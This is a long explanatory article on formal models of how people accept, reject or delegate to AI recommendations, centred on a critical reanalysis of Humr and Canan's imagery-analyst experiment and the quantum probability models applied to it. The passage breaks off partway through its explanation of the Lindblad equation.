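# Modelling how people accept or reject AI recommendations

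## What the models describe: a person, a recommendation and a choice

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer or an action and a person makes the final choice. A radiologist reads a scan with a program's finding beside it, a judge setting bail has a risk score in the file, and a military analyst checks the labels that software has put on an aerial photograph. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have built formal models of when people accept or reject such proposals, and of what an observer can infer when a person expresses no view. The mathematics comes from probability theory, signal detection, Bayesian statistics and economics. One line of work also uses the probability rules of quantum theory, without the physics.

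Much of the interest comes from organisations that rely on a person as a safeguard. Some laws and military rules require such a person, usually called a "human in the loop". In *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2025) take this to mean someone who takes part in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They list nine reasons for including a person, among them correcting the system's errors, slowing the process down, carrying the liability and preserving a human job. A long run of agreement with the system could be a bad sign if the person is there to catch errors, but unimportant if the aim is to preserve a job.

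### One image, two decisions

An analyst is looking at an aerial photograph in which software has drawn a box round a grey shape and labelled it "military vehicle". That label is the recommendation, meaning the answer or action that an AI system proposes to the person who decides. The analyst can accept the label or replace it. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024) reports an experiment built on a task of this kind. Participants played imagery analysts and received pictures in which a simulated AI had classified and counted the objects. Every picture left them something to judge, because either the scene was ambiguous or overlapping annotations hid details.

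Identifying the grey shape is classification, and deciding to act on it, for example by firing, is engagement. An analyst may be certain what the vehicle is and still have good reason to hold fire because of who is standing next to it. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, makes this distinction in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system. Such a system may track and identify potential targets and bring them to an operator's attention, provided the operator keeps control over selecting them for engagement. However, the directive's glossary blurs the distinction by defining target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported in June that the president had ordered an update to the directive, which may clarify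 the terms.

The line matters for modelling because mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences. Data on how analysts label pictures don't show how they would weigh a mistaken shot against a missed target. The default also matters, because when AI initiates an action, a human monitor who says nothing may let it go ahead. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, revised US targeting doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and envisages systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor.

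### Agreement, adoption, trust and delegation

Suppose the analyst's final answer is "military vehicle", the same as the AI's label. This is agreement, whatever the reason for it. It is also adoption if the analyst gave that answer because the AI did, and would otherwise have answered differently or had not formed an answer of their own. The log is enough to identify agreement, but identifying adoption also requires knowing the analyst's own answer, which may never have been recorded or even formed. Reliance is the analyst's general tendency, over many pictures, to let the recommendation determine their answer. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

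Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a November 2026 paper on how people choose among AI advisors, follows this definition and reserves the word "reliance" for acting on that party's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Where researchers have measured both, the link is moderate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which leaves more than 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

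Delegation means handing a current or future decision to the AI system. Humr and Canan asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate, and explained that the AI would then catalogue the image as marked, for faster processing in the future. They use this rating as a stand-in for trust, arguing that people who delegate are acting on trust. The measure is convenient, but an overworked analyst might delegate despite having little trust in the AI, and a careful one might accept its label for one image but refuse to let it decide on later ones.

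### Three experimental formats

Adoption depends on what the analyst would have answered without the recommendation, so the order in which an experimenter presents information determines how much anyone can learn about adoption.

In the answer-first format, the analyst labels the picture unaided, then sees the AI's label and may revise their own. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call this the sequential paradigm. It comes from research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. If the analyst writes "lorry", sees "tank" and changes the answer to "tank", researchers can see the influence of the advice in the data. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this format.

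In the advice-first format, the AI's label is on the screen from the start and the analyst gives one answer. Tejeda and colleagues call this format concurrent and note that it is closer to much real work, since showing the recommendation at once saves time. Without an unaided answer to compare, researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate alone how much of the agreement comes from adopting the AI's label. They can collect unaided answers on separate trials and use them to estimate the probability of adoption, called latent reliance, which cannot be observed directly.

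In Humr and Canan's experiment, everyone saw the AI's annotations of the pictures. One group had to agree or disagree with them, while the other only acknowledged having seen them. Both groups then gave the delegation rating. Comparing the groups tests whether stating an opinion changes the decision that follows. The experiment cannot measure adoption, because nobody labelled the pictures unaided. In similar earlier experiments, participants either judged a face good or bad before choosing to attack or withdraw, or chose directly.

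*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes variants that make people wait 30 seconds for the advice or show it only on request. All of these designs influence the behaviour they are used to measure. The same paper cites a finding that participants were 65 per cent more likely to revise their answers when they had answered first than when the advice came first. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li and Lu, 2024) adds that making people deliberate before they see the advice may reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. An adoption rate from an answer-first laboratory study therefore may not hold in an office where people see the label from the start.

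### Which cases reveal reliance

Once a person's first answer is recorded, the experimenter can sort the pictures by whether the person, the AI, both or neither was right. In the simplest task, the only labels are "vehicle" and "no vehicle".

| Analyst's first answer | AI's label | If the analyst keeps the first answer | If the analyst switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No information: the two already match | No adoption: the analyst has left the AI's answer |
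| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | No information: the two already match | No adoption: the analyst has left the AI's answer |

Only the two middle rows, where the analyst's first answer differs from the AI's, can show whether the analyst accepted or rejected the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses these four outcomes and states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice coincide. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the person's own answer differed from it, so the level is undefined if the two never differ.

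That definition also works better when there are many labels. Tejeda and colleagues gave participants 16 categories, so a person and an AI could both be wrong in different ways. Someone who switches from their own wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer has adopted the advice, but a table sorted by correctness would not show it.

Studies define overreliance differently, so two papers can report overreliance rates that refer to different events. Raees and Papangelis describe ten of the studies they reviewed as taking the "traditional view", which compares only the AI's advice with the person's final answer. On that view, an analyst who gives the same wrong answer as the AI has over-relied, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's label. Another ten studies also consider the person's first answer.

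An invented example shows how the middle rows affect accuracy. Out of 100 pictures, the analyst and the AI are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the analyst is right on 10. Suppose the analyst switches to the AI's answer on 15 of these last 30 pictures, the informative ones, for a reliance level of one half. If the AI was right on all 15, the analyst finishes with 85 correct answers. If the AI was wrong on 10 of the 15, the analyst finishes with 65, despite the same level of reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore separate the loss from relying too much or too little from what they call discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is more likely than the person to be right.

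Signal detection theory draws a related distinction between sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, measured in standard deviations. Each use of d' should specify the two kinds, because an analyst may be good at telling vehicles from sheds but poor at telling the AI's correct labels from its wrong ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person requires before giving a particular response, independent of sensitivity. For example, one analyst might accept 84 per cent of correct labels and 50 per cent of wrong ones, while a colleague accepts 50 per cent of correct labels and 16 per cent of wrong ones. Under the standard assumption that the evidence for correct and wrong labels follows two equally wide bell curves, both have a d' of about 1 for telling correct labels from wrong ones, but the colleague requires more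 evidence before accepting a label.

Averages can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the gain did not come from participants catching more of the AI's mistakes. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

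### When the person has said nothing

A preference is unstated when the person doesn't say whether they agree with the recommendation. Suppose a log has 100 labels, of which 60 are marked "agree", 20 are marked "disagree" and 20 are blank. Agreement is 80 per cent if the blanks count as consent, 60 per cent if they count as dissent and 75 per cent if they are left out. How to treat the blanks depends on what a blank means, and it can mean four things.

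An analyst's answer may be missing because the software never asked for it. The analyst may have had a firm opinion but no chance to record it, as with Humr and Canan's participants who only acknowledged the advice. Or the question may have appeared and the analyst skipped it. Such gaps are seldom random, since people skip questions when they are rushed or the picture is hard, and a model that ignores them will describe the easy pictures. The analyst may also have been undecided. Finally, they may have passed the picture on to a supervisor or a colleague. Referral has its own drawbacks and belongs in a model as a third option beside accepting and rejecting.

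Humr and colleagues distinguish an opinion that nobody recorded from one that does not exist. The first is epistemic uncertainty, an observer's lack of knowledge about the person's state, which more information would remove. The second is ontic uncertainty, the person's own indecision. A blank record looks the same in either case, so the modeller has to state which kind of uncertainty it represents.

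### The arithmetic of asked and unasked groups

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing among the cases where another is true. Suppose 100 analysts see a label on a picture and say whether they agree with it, and 60 do. Of those 60, 30 would delegate such pictures to the AI in future, so the probability of delegating given agreement is 0.50. Of the 40 who disagree, 10 would delegate, so the probability of delegating given disagreement is 0.25. Reversing the order of the conditions changes the result. Of the 40 analysts who would delegate, 30 agree with the label, so the probability of agreement given delegating is 0.75.

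The law of total probability puts the pieces back together. The chance of an outcome equals its chance in each case, weighted by how likely each case is, and summed:

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

With the numbers above, 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40, which is simply 30 analysts plus 10 out of 100.

Suppose another 100 analysts see the same label and go straight to the delegation question. If they silently agree and disagree in the same proportions as the first group, and act on those views in the same way, about 40 of them should delegate. If only 30 do, the figures within each group are still consistent, but a gap too large for chance would mean that asking about agreement changes what people think or do next. Quantum models represent such a gap by adding an interference term to the classical weighted sum, which here would be −0.10.

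Humr and Canan count three adjustable quantities in their classical model of the experiment: the chance of agreeing, the chance of delegating after agreeing, and the chance of delegating after disagreeing. All three come directly from the group that stated a view. Together they determine, by the law of total probability, what the delegation rate in the other group should be. That rate is observed separately, so it can show the model to be wrong.

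### What a model is for

Some models describe a person's behaviour by estimating a quantity, such as how readily an analyst defers to a confident AI. Researchers can test such a model by checking whether an independent measurement agrees with its estimate. For example, Tejeda and colleagues use an experiment in which people see the AI's advice before answering to estimate their reliance on it, which can't be observed directly. They then compare this estimate with the switching observed in an experiment in which people answer before seeing the advice.

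Prediction requires less insight and more accuracy. Li and Lu judge their model by how well it forecasts people's decisions compared with rival methods, and the fair test is on decisions that were not used to fit it. A model can predict decisions well without explaining what causes them. If analysts accept 95 of every 100 labels, the rule "the analyst always accepts" is right 95 per cent of the time, but it gives no information about whether they looked at the picture.

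A model can also set a standard, as when Guo and colleagues calculate the best score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could expect from the same information. People scoring lower does not show that the standard is wrong. A critic has to challenge the model's assumptions, especially those about what the person knows and what counts as a good result. For example, a higher penalty for missing a vehicle may change the ideal policy even if analysts behave exactly as before.

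## Imagery analysts asked, or not asked, whether they agree with the AI

Well before anyone applied the method to AI advice, psychologists were comparing people who state an opinion with people who don't. Humr and Canan built on experiments that used photographs of faces and had enough participants to show what a reliable gap between the two conditions looks like.

### Good or bad, attack or withdraw

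Townsend and colleagues devised the face task in 2000. Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky gave a version of it to 26 students in *Empirical comparison of Markov and quantum models of decision making* (2009). The students imagined meeting two peoples on another planet, the mostly friendly Adoks and the mostly hostile Lorks. They then saw 34 photographs of men's faces, half narrow and half wide. A narrow face had a 60 per cent chance of belonging to a Lork, and a wide face a 40 per cent chance. Attacking was the right response to 70 per cent of Lorks and 30 per cent of Adoks. The best policy for narrow faces was always to attack, which succeeded only 54 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30).

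On some trials, students categorised a face as Adok (good) or Lork (bad) before choosing to attack or withdraw. On others, they only chose an action. Categorising first made almost no difference for wide faces, but students attacked narrow faces 59 per cent of the time after categorising and 69 per cent of the time without it. A gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 2 experiments out of 100.

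The 69 per cent attack rate is higher than the law of total probability allows if students acted on silent opinions in the same way as on stated ones. Students attacked 63 per cent of the narrow faces they had called bad and 41 per cent of those they had called good. Under that assumption, the overall rate is a weighted average of those two figures, so it can't exceed 63 per cent, however many students silently thought the face was bad.

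However, the action-only trials all came in the last block of the experiment, and something else about that block may have raised the rate. A third type of trial gives some reason to suspect this. When students chose the action first and categorised the face afterwards, they attacked narrow faces 60 per cent of the time. Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that on these trials students categorised the face in their heads before acting and reported the category later, which would mean that expecting the question had much the same effect on their choices as answering it first.

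*Interference effects of categorization on decision making* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2016) reports three larger experiments with 721 students in total. In the first two, which had 455 participants, students attacked likely-bad faces 3.5 percentage points more often when they were not asked to categorize the faces first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). For likely-good faces, the difference was 0.8 points and the interval included zero. The effect was therefore still present, but at about a third of its original size. The strangest feature of the 2009 data almost disappeared in the second experiment, where students attacked 60 per cent of likely-bad faces on action-only trials and 61 per cent of those they had just called bad.

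The third experiment varied how often the appropriate action earned a reward. The gap was still about 3 points at 60 per cent, but it disappeared at 80 per cent. Asking seems to matter more when people are unsure what to do.

In the second and third experiments, the computer displayed the category on some trials. With rewards at 70 per cent, students attacked 69 per cent of likely-bad faces when the computer identified them as bad, compared with 61 per cent when the students had classified them as bad themselves. They gave the computer's classification more weight than their own, which was sensible because it was always correct, as an AI's recommendation may not be.

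### From faces to annotated images

Wang and Busemeyer give the example of a military operator who has to categorise someone as an enemy before deciding whether to attack. Humr and Canan extend the example to AI, treating target identification as the classification and target engagement as the decision. They also cite accidents in which people misread information from automated systems. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in Iraq Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft.

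The parallel fits the face task better than the imagery experiment. Students in the face task chose whether to attack and immediately learned whether they had chosen well. In the second step of the imagery experiment, participants only gave a delegation rating and did not decide whether to engage anything.

Humr and Canan recruited 149 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 43 students at a graduate school for military officers. Each of the 192 participants worked through 21 annotated images. The simulated AI was right 48 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. To prevent participants from learning how reliable any one system was, the researchers told them that several AI systems had produced the annotations, but not which system had produced each one. After agreeing, disagreeing or simply acknowledging the advice,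 participants had between 5 and 35 seconds for the delegation rating and could not move on sooner. A rating of 75 or more counted as delegation.

Humr and Canan publish proportions without the counts behind them. The proportions match whole numbers of answers, between 248 and 281 for each waiting time and 1,860 in all, so the asked group's responses can be reconstructed. The group agreed with the AI 76 per cent of the time. If the AI was right on 10 of the 21 images, they must have accepted more than half of its wrong annotations, even assuming they accepted every correct one. It is unknown how much of this agreement was adoption.

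The same reconstruction shows that agreement and delegation were only loosely connected. Participants delegated 67 per cent of the time after agreeing with the AI and 20 per cent of the time after disagreeing. By the experiment's definition, delegating after disagreeing meant filing an image under an annotation they had just rejected. Some may have been thinking of future images, and others may not have been paying attention.

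### The two-step model

The classical account of this experiment is a Markov model, in which a person is always in a definite state, even if an observer doesn't know which, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. An analyst moves first to "agree" or "disagree", then to "delegate" or "not delegate". In this model, an analyst who only acknowledges the advice also agrees or disagrees with it before deciding whether to delegate, but doesn't say so.

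For the 5-second wait, the reconstructed counts are 176 agreements and 72 disagreements. Participants delegated after 105 of the agreements and 10 of the disagreements. These counts give the model's three quantities, and the law of total probability then predicts the delegation rate for the group that gave no opinion:

0.7097 × 0.5966 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.4637

The observed rate in that group was 0.4118, which is 0.0519 lower.

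The multiplication gives the asked group's overall delegation rate, which is 115 out of 248, or 0.4637. The test of total probability therefore only compares how often the two groups delegated. Any difference between these rates counts as a violation, even if it comes from who happened to be in each group.

The table gives the comparison for all seven waiting times. Humr and Canan report every column except the last, which is a separate estimate calculated from their proportions.

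| Wait | Asked group: agreed | Asked group: delegated | Unasked group: delegated | Gap | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.7097 | 0.4637 | 0.4118 | −0.0519 | 0.044 |
| 10 s | 0.8495 | 0.6344 | 0.6097 | −0.0247 | 0.041 |
| 15 s | 0.6231 | 0.4654 | 0.4559 | −0.0095 | 0.043 |
| 20 s | 0.6833 | 0.4875 | 0.4926 | +0.0050 | 0.043 |
| 25 s | 0.8566 | 0.6604 | 0.6182 | −0.0422 | 0.041 |
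| 30 s | 0.8327 | 0.6208 | 0.5941 | −0.0267 | 0.042 |
| 35 s | 0.7907 | 0.5581 | 0.5257 | −0.0324 | 0.043 |

People who had stated an opinion delegated more often than those who had not at six of the seven waiting times. In the face experiments, stating a category had made people attack less often. Attacking and delegating are different acts, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the face experiments gave no reason to expect that stating an opinion would increase delegation.

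### Are the gaps violations?

In their abstract, Humr and Canan report violations of total probability at all seven waiting times, but in the body of the paper they claim them for most. They report no significance test or standard errors, so it is premature to call the differences violations. Two groups of people will almost never delegate at exactly the same rate, even if the question has no effect.

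The standard error measures how much a gap would typically vary from one sample to the next. If the 192 participants split evenly and saw three images at each waiting time, each group would supply up to 288 answers per waiting time, which is in line with the reconstructed 248 to 281. For two independent groups with delegation rates p₁ and p₂ and n₁ and n₂ answers, the standard error of the gap is:

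√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 248 answers in the asked group and about 270 in the other, the standard error of the gap for the 5-second wait is 0.044. The 95 per cent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the gap, runs from roughly −0.14 to +0.03 and so includes zero. This gap is the largest of the seven, and at 1.2 standard errors, none of the others is further from zero relative to its error.

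The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the formula treats every answer as if it came from a different person. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so three answers from one of them carry less information than one answer each from three people. Humr and Canan also describe the whole design as "between subjects", which could mean that each participant had the same waiting time for all 21 images. In that case, the roughly 288 answers per group at each waiting time would come from only about 14 people, and the errors could be two or three times as large.

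The gaps' consistent direction is better evidence than any one gap, but it could still be due to chance. Seven tosses of a fair coin give at least six heads or at least six tails about one time in eight, and these gaps are not independent if the same people contributed to all of them. The average gap is −0.026, and its standard error would be about 0.016 if every answer were independent, so the average is also too close to zero to rule out chance.

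The data are compatible with asking making no difference and with it making a larger difference than in the face experiments. An experimenter would need around 1,600 independent answers per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 percentage points. Wang and Busemeyer could detect a smaller gap because each of their students did both kinds of trial, which removed most of the variation between people.

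The journal published the anonymous peer reviews of Humr and Canan's paper. One of the two reviewers praised the design and writing but found the results on intermediate judgments "not convincing" and called the interference effects negligible. The standard errors support this criticism.

### How well the classical model does

The classical model predicts the unasked group's behaviour rather well. Its predictions for the seven waiting times range from 46 to 66 per cent, and the largest error is about 5 percentage points. The unasked group also delegated more at the waiting times where the asked group agreed more, with a correlation of 0.88 across the seven times. The unasked group seems to have responded to the images much as the asked group did.

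Agreement ranged from 62 per cent at 15 seconds to 86 per cent at 25 seconds. The waiting time itself is an unlikely cause, because participants agreed or disagreed before the timed rating began. A likelier explanation is that some waiting times happened to come with more convincing annotations. Any conclusion about how delegation changes with time is therefore doubtful, but the comparison between groups is sound if both groups saw the same images at each waiting time.

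At every waiting time, the unasked group's delegation rate lies between the asked group's rates after agreeing and after disagreeing. So even if a larger experiment confirmed the gap, the imagery data would lack the feature that made the first face experiment so puzzling. At 5 seconds, for example, the model matches the observed delegation rate of 0.4118 if 60 per cent of the unasked participants silently agreed, compared with the 71 per cent who agreed when asked. The question may have made people look harder at the image, or nudged the undecided towards saying yes. It may also have affected the decision to delegate, if people who had just agreed with an annotation felt they should delegate to be consistent.

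These explanations are classical, but Wang and Busemeyer prove that every Markov model of the task obeys the law of total probability unless its parameters change when the question is asked. If a modeller lets them change, the model can fit any of these gaps, and Humr and Canan rightly object that the experiment can no longer test it. They instead use a quantum model, in which an analyst who has not answered need not be in a state of either agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

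An explanation of this kind needs independent evidence. Wang and Busemeyer rejected the idea that the category question simply made students pay more attention to the face. They reasoned that closer attention should have led students to call more of the likely-bad faces bad, and so to attack more often after categorising, but students attacked less often. In their first experiment, students also categorised faces in almost the same proportions whether or not an action followed. An imagery experiment could include a similar check by asking a third group only whether they agreed with the AI.

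### The threshold and the stakes

The delegation rates depend on counting ratings of 75 or more as delegation. Humr and Canan give two reasons for this cutoff. First, the ratings fell into two clusters, with a large share above 55, so the midpoint of the scale seemed arbitrary. Second, earlier studies had found that people trusted an AI or a robot only when it performed correctly 70 to 80 per cent of the time. But although both scales run from 0 to 100, that range describes how reliable a machine has to be, while the ratings describe how likely a person is to delegate.

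A cut-off can also exaggerate a small difference or hide a large one. With a cut-off of 75, if everyone in one group gave a rating of 76 and everyone in the other gave 74, the delegation rates would be 100 per cent and zero, but if the ratings were 70 and 20, both rates would be zero. Humr and Canan say that thresholds of 50 and 60 produced larger deviations, so they did not pick 75 to make the effect look big. But with about 270 answers per group, a gap between rates near 50 per cent would have to exceed roughly 8 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

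Comparing average ratings would avoid the problem. The law of total probability has a counterpart for averages, in which the overall mean rating is the average of the mean after agreeing and the mean after disagreeing, weighted by how often people agree and disagree. Humr and Canan plot the mean ratings and describe a consistent boost in the group that gave an opinion. Testing the difference in those means, while allowing for repeated answers from the same person, would use the information that the threshold discards.

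Participants also faced no consequences for delegating an image with the wrong annotation, which Humr and Canan list among the study's limitations. They ask whether people would choose differently if mistakes reduced their pay. The face experiments suggest that they might, since the effect of asking disappeared when the appropriate action became more reliably rewarding. Real analysts may also have a supervisor, a backlog and memories of the software's past mistakes, any of which could affect their decisions more than an extra question on the screen.

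### Related experiments

The closest support comes from a dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, where Humr and Canan also worked. In *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance*, Torner (2023) had 118 people identify drones in images with the help of automated decision aids. Some rated their trust in the aid more often than others during the task. Torner found that these ratings increased both reliance on the aid and the trust participants reported afterwards, but had no effect on response time. The effect is in the same direction as Humr and Canan's, and the outcome is closer to real use because participants were identifying objects with the aid's help.

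This is a related finding rather than a replication, however, because rating trust differs from agreeing with a particular annotation. A rating question may prompt people to think about the aid in general, whereas an agree-or-disagree question directs them to the image. In *Impact of Language Manipulation on Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, a master's thesis that Canan and Humr advised, Dubois and Raymond (2024) extended the original experiment by adding explicit language about trust to the intermediate question.

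There is little research on the two-step task, even without AI. In *Integrating Categorization and Decision‐Making*, Zheng, Busemeyer and Nosofsky (2023) note that few studies have examined how categorising and deciding interact. Yet Humr and colleagues later cited the imagery experiment as showing violations similar to those found with faces, which gives the experiment more weight than its sample justifies.

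Torner draws a practical conclusion that holds whichever model is right. If asking people about their trust makes them rely more on a system, such questions may help to adjust reliance but are a poor way to measure trust without disturbing it. The same would apply to an "agree" button added to create a record of human review. The button may change how much the analyst relies on the AI, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the AI is right.

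## The quantum probability account of an unstated preference

The Markov model assumes that an analyst who only acknowledges the AI's label has a private opinion of it. Under quantum probability, the analyst can instead be in a state that is neither agreement nor disagreement, and the question helps to create the answer.

Psychologists call this approach quantum cognition. In their 2022 review, *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer, two leading researchers in the field, explain that psychologists borrow only quantum theory's rules for calculating probabilities and make no claim about quantum processes in the brain. Humr and colleagues, who recommend these rules for modelling decisions people make with AI, say the same in their 2025 paper.

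### Amplitudes and superposition

A classical model gives each possible answer a probability, while a quantum model gives it an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability. If an analyst's amplitudes for agreeing and disagreeing are 0.84 and 0.54, the probabilities are about 0.71 and 0.29. Amplitudes can also be negative or complex (a complex number has a direction as well as a size). Changing the amplitude for disagreeing to −0.54 would leave both probabilities unchanged, so the sign makes no difference if someone simply asks for the analyst's opinion. The sign matters when the model adds amplitudes, because a positive and a negative one partly cancel.

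The analyst's state can be pictured as an arrow of length 1, with a horizontal axis for agreeing and a vertical axis for disagreeing. An arrow that points between the axes is a superposition of the two answers. The probability of each answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that answer's axis. If the analyst says "agree", the arrow moves onto the "agree" axis, which physicists call collapse, so an analyst who heard the same question again immediately would give the same answer.

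An analyst in a superposition has no opinion yet, so the uncertainty is in the analyst's own state (ontic). In a crowd where 71 per cent of analysts silently agree and 29 per cent silently disagree, everyone already has an opinion and the uncertainty is only the observer's (epistemic). If an experimenter asks everyone, both descriptions predict the same 71 agreements in every 100. The predictions can differ only about what people do later if nobody has asked them, so Humr and Canan needed a group that only acknowledged the advice.

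The delegation decision has its own pair of axes on the same sheet, at an angle to the first pair. An arrow lying along "agree" points partly towards "delegate" and partly towards "not delegate", so a person who has decided to agree is still undecided about delegating. Such questions are called incompatible, and the order in which a person answers them can affect the results. If the two pairs of axes line up, the questions are compatible and classical probability applies.

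In *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) expect a person's and an AI's perspectives to be incompatible when the two disagree, as when a car's driving assistant brakes unexpectedly. But disagreement alone doesn't make two perspectives incompatible. A driver can believe that the road is clear, learn that the car has detected an obstacle, and weigh the two using ordinary probability. Evidence for incompatibility has to come from behaviour, such as answers that change with the order of the questions.

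### Two routes to delegation

An analyst can reach delegation through agreement or through disagreement. The amplitude for a route is the product of the amplitudes for its steps, so its size is the square root of the route's probability. With the figures for the 5-second wait, the sizes are:

- through agreement: √(0.7097 × 0.5966) = 0.651
- through disagreement: √(0.2903 × 0.1389) = 0.201

When the analyst states an opinion, the answer settles which route they are on. The model squares each amplitude and adds the results, which gives the classical total of 0.4637. When nobody asks, both routes remain open, and the model adds the amplitudes before squaring. If a and b are the two amplitudes and θ is the angle between their directions, called the phase, then:

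P(delegate) = |a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos θ

The last part is the interference term. It appears for the same reason that (a + b)² contains 2ab as well as a² and b². At 5 seconds, the formula becomes:

P(delegate) = 0.4637 + 0.2613 cos θ

A cosine can take any value from −1 to 1, so the interference term can raise or lower the delegation rate by up to about 0.26. The unasked group delegated at a rate of 0.4118, which is 0.0519 below the classical total. Matching that difference requires a cosine of −0.0519 / 0.2613, or about −0.20, which corresponds to a phase of about 101 degrees.

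The formula can match any delegation rate between 20 and 73 per cent. If the unasked group had delegated 60 per cent of the time, a cosine of 0.52 would have fitted just as well. The experiment does not measure the phase independently, so matching the observed rate is not evidence for the model. A cosine of zero, the classical value, also remains plausible, since the sampling error in the gap allows cosines from roughly −0.53 to 0.13.

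A theory that fixed the phase in advance would make a real prediction. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, Wang and Busemeyer did something like this for the face task, using the rewards for each action and the idea that people make their beliefs and actions consistent. The imagery experiment had no rewards from which to derive such a prediction.

### Why two states are too few

Another problem with the two-state model is that it requires x + y = 1 for any choice of phase, where x is the delegation rate after agreeing and y is the rate after disagreeing. The probabilities of delegating and not delegating must sum to 1, so interference must raise one by as much as it lowers the other. The interference term for delegating is proportional to √(xy), and the term for not delegating is proportional to √((1 − x)(1 − y)). The two terms can cancel for every starting state of the analyst only if these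 quantities are equal, which requires x + y = 1.

The model requires the delegation rates after agreeing and after disagreeing to sum to 1. At a waiting time of 5 seconds, analysts delegated 60 per cent of the time after agreeing but only 14 per cent after disagreeing, a sum of 0.74. Based on the reconstructed counts, this sum is nearly five standard errors below 1 if all the answers were independent. Even if repeated answers from the same people doubled the standard error, the shortfall would be hard to attribute to chance. At the other waiting times, the sums range from 0.80 to 1.01.

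In the original face experiment, students chose to attack 63 per cent of the narrow faces they had called bad and 41 per cent of those they had called good. These rates sum to 104 per cent, close to the 100 per cent the model requires. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, use the narrow faces as a worked example of the two-state model, but note that the results for wide faces do not fit it.

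### The four-state model

Humr and Canan therefore move to a model with four states, which combine each view of the label with each decision about delegation:

1. agree and delegate
2. agree and do not delegate
3. disagree and delegate
4. disagree and do not delegate

An analyst who has just agreed is in a superposition of the first two states, and one who has just disagreed is in a superposition of the last two. An analyst who has said nothing is in a superposition of all four. The amplitudes change while the analyst considers whether to delegate. The probability of delegating is the sum of the squared amplitudes for the two states that include delegating.

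This removes the restriction on the two delegation rates. With two ways to delegate and two ways not to, analysts may mostly refuse to delegate whether they agreed or disagreed. The interference term can still raise or lower the delegation rate by up to 0.26 at 5 seconds.

However, the extra freedom makes the four-state model harder to test. The Markov model uses three of the experiment's four figures for each waiting time to predict the fourth. Without further restrictions, the four-state model can match all four, so those figures can't disprove it.

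### How the state changes over time

The model that Humr and Canan fit to their data is a quantum open system, which combines quantum and Markov behaviour in one equation. It represents the analyst's state by a density matrix, written ρ, which is a table of numbers that covers both kinds of uncertainty. For the agree-or-disagree question, the superposition described above and the crowd of silent agreers and disagreers have these density matrices:

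| | Superposition: agree | Superposition: disagree | Crowd: agree | Crowd: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

The diagonal entries, 0.71 and 0.29, are the probabilities of the two answers. The off-diagonal entries, which make interference possible, are 0.45 in the superposition and zero in the crowd. As they shrink towards zero, a superposition turns into an ordinary mixture, a process called decoherence.

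For the fit, Humr and Canan replace the four states with 21 levels of willingness to delegate. The Lindblad equation, which physicists use for systems that interact with their surroundings, describes how the density matrix changes:

dρ/dt = −i(1 − α)[H, ρ] + α Σ γᵢⱼ (LᵢⱼρLᵢⱼ† − ½{Lᵢⱼ†Lᵢⱼ, ρ})

The left-hand side is the rate at which the state changes. On the right, the first term contains the quantum behaviour:

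- **i** is the square root of −1.
- **H**, the Hamiltonian, is a matrix that controls how amplitude moves among the levels. Its diagonal entries draw the analyst towards higher or lower ratings, and the entries beside the diagonal let amplitude spread to neighbouring levels.
- **[H, ρ]** is short for Hρ − ρH. By itself, this term makes the expected rating swing up and down without settling.

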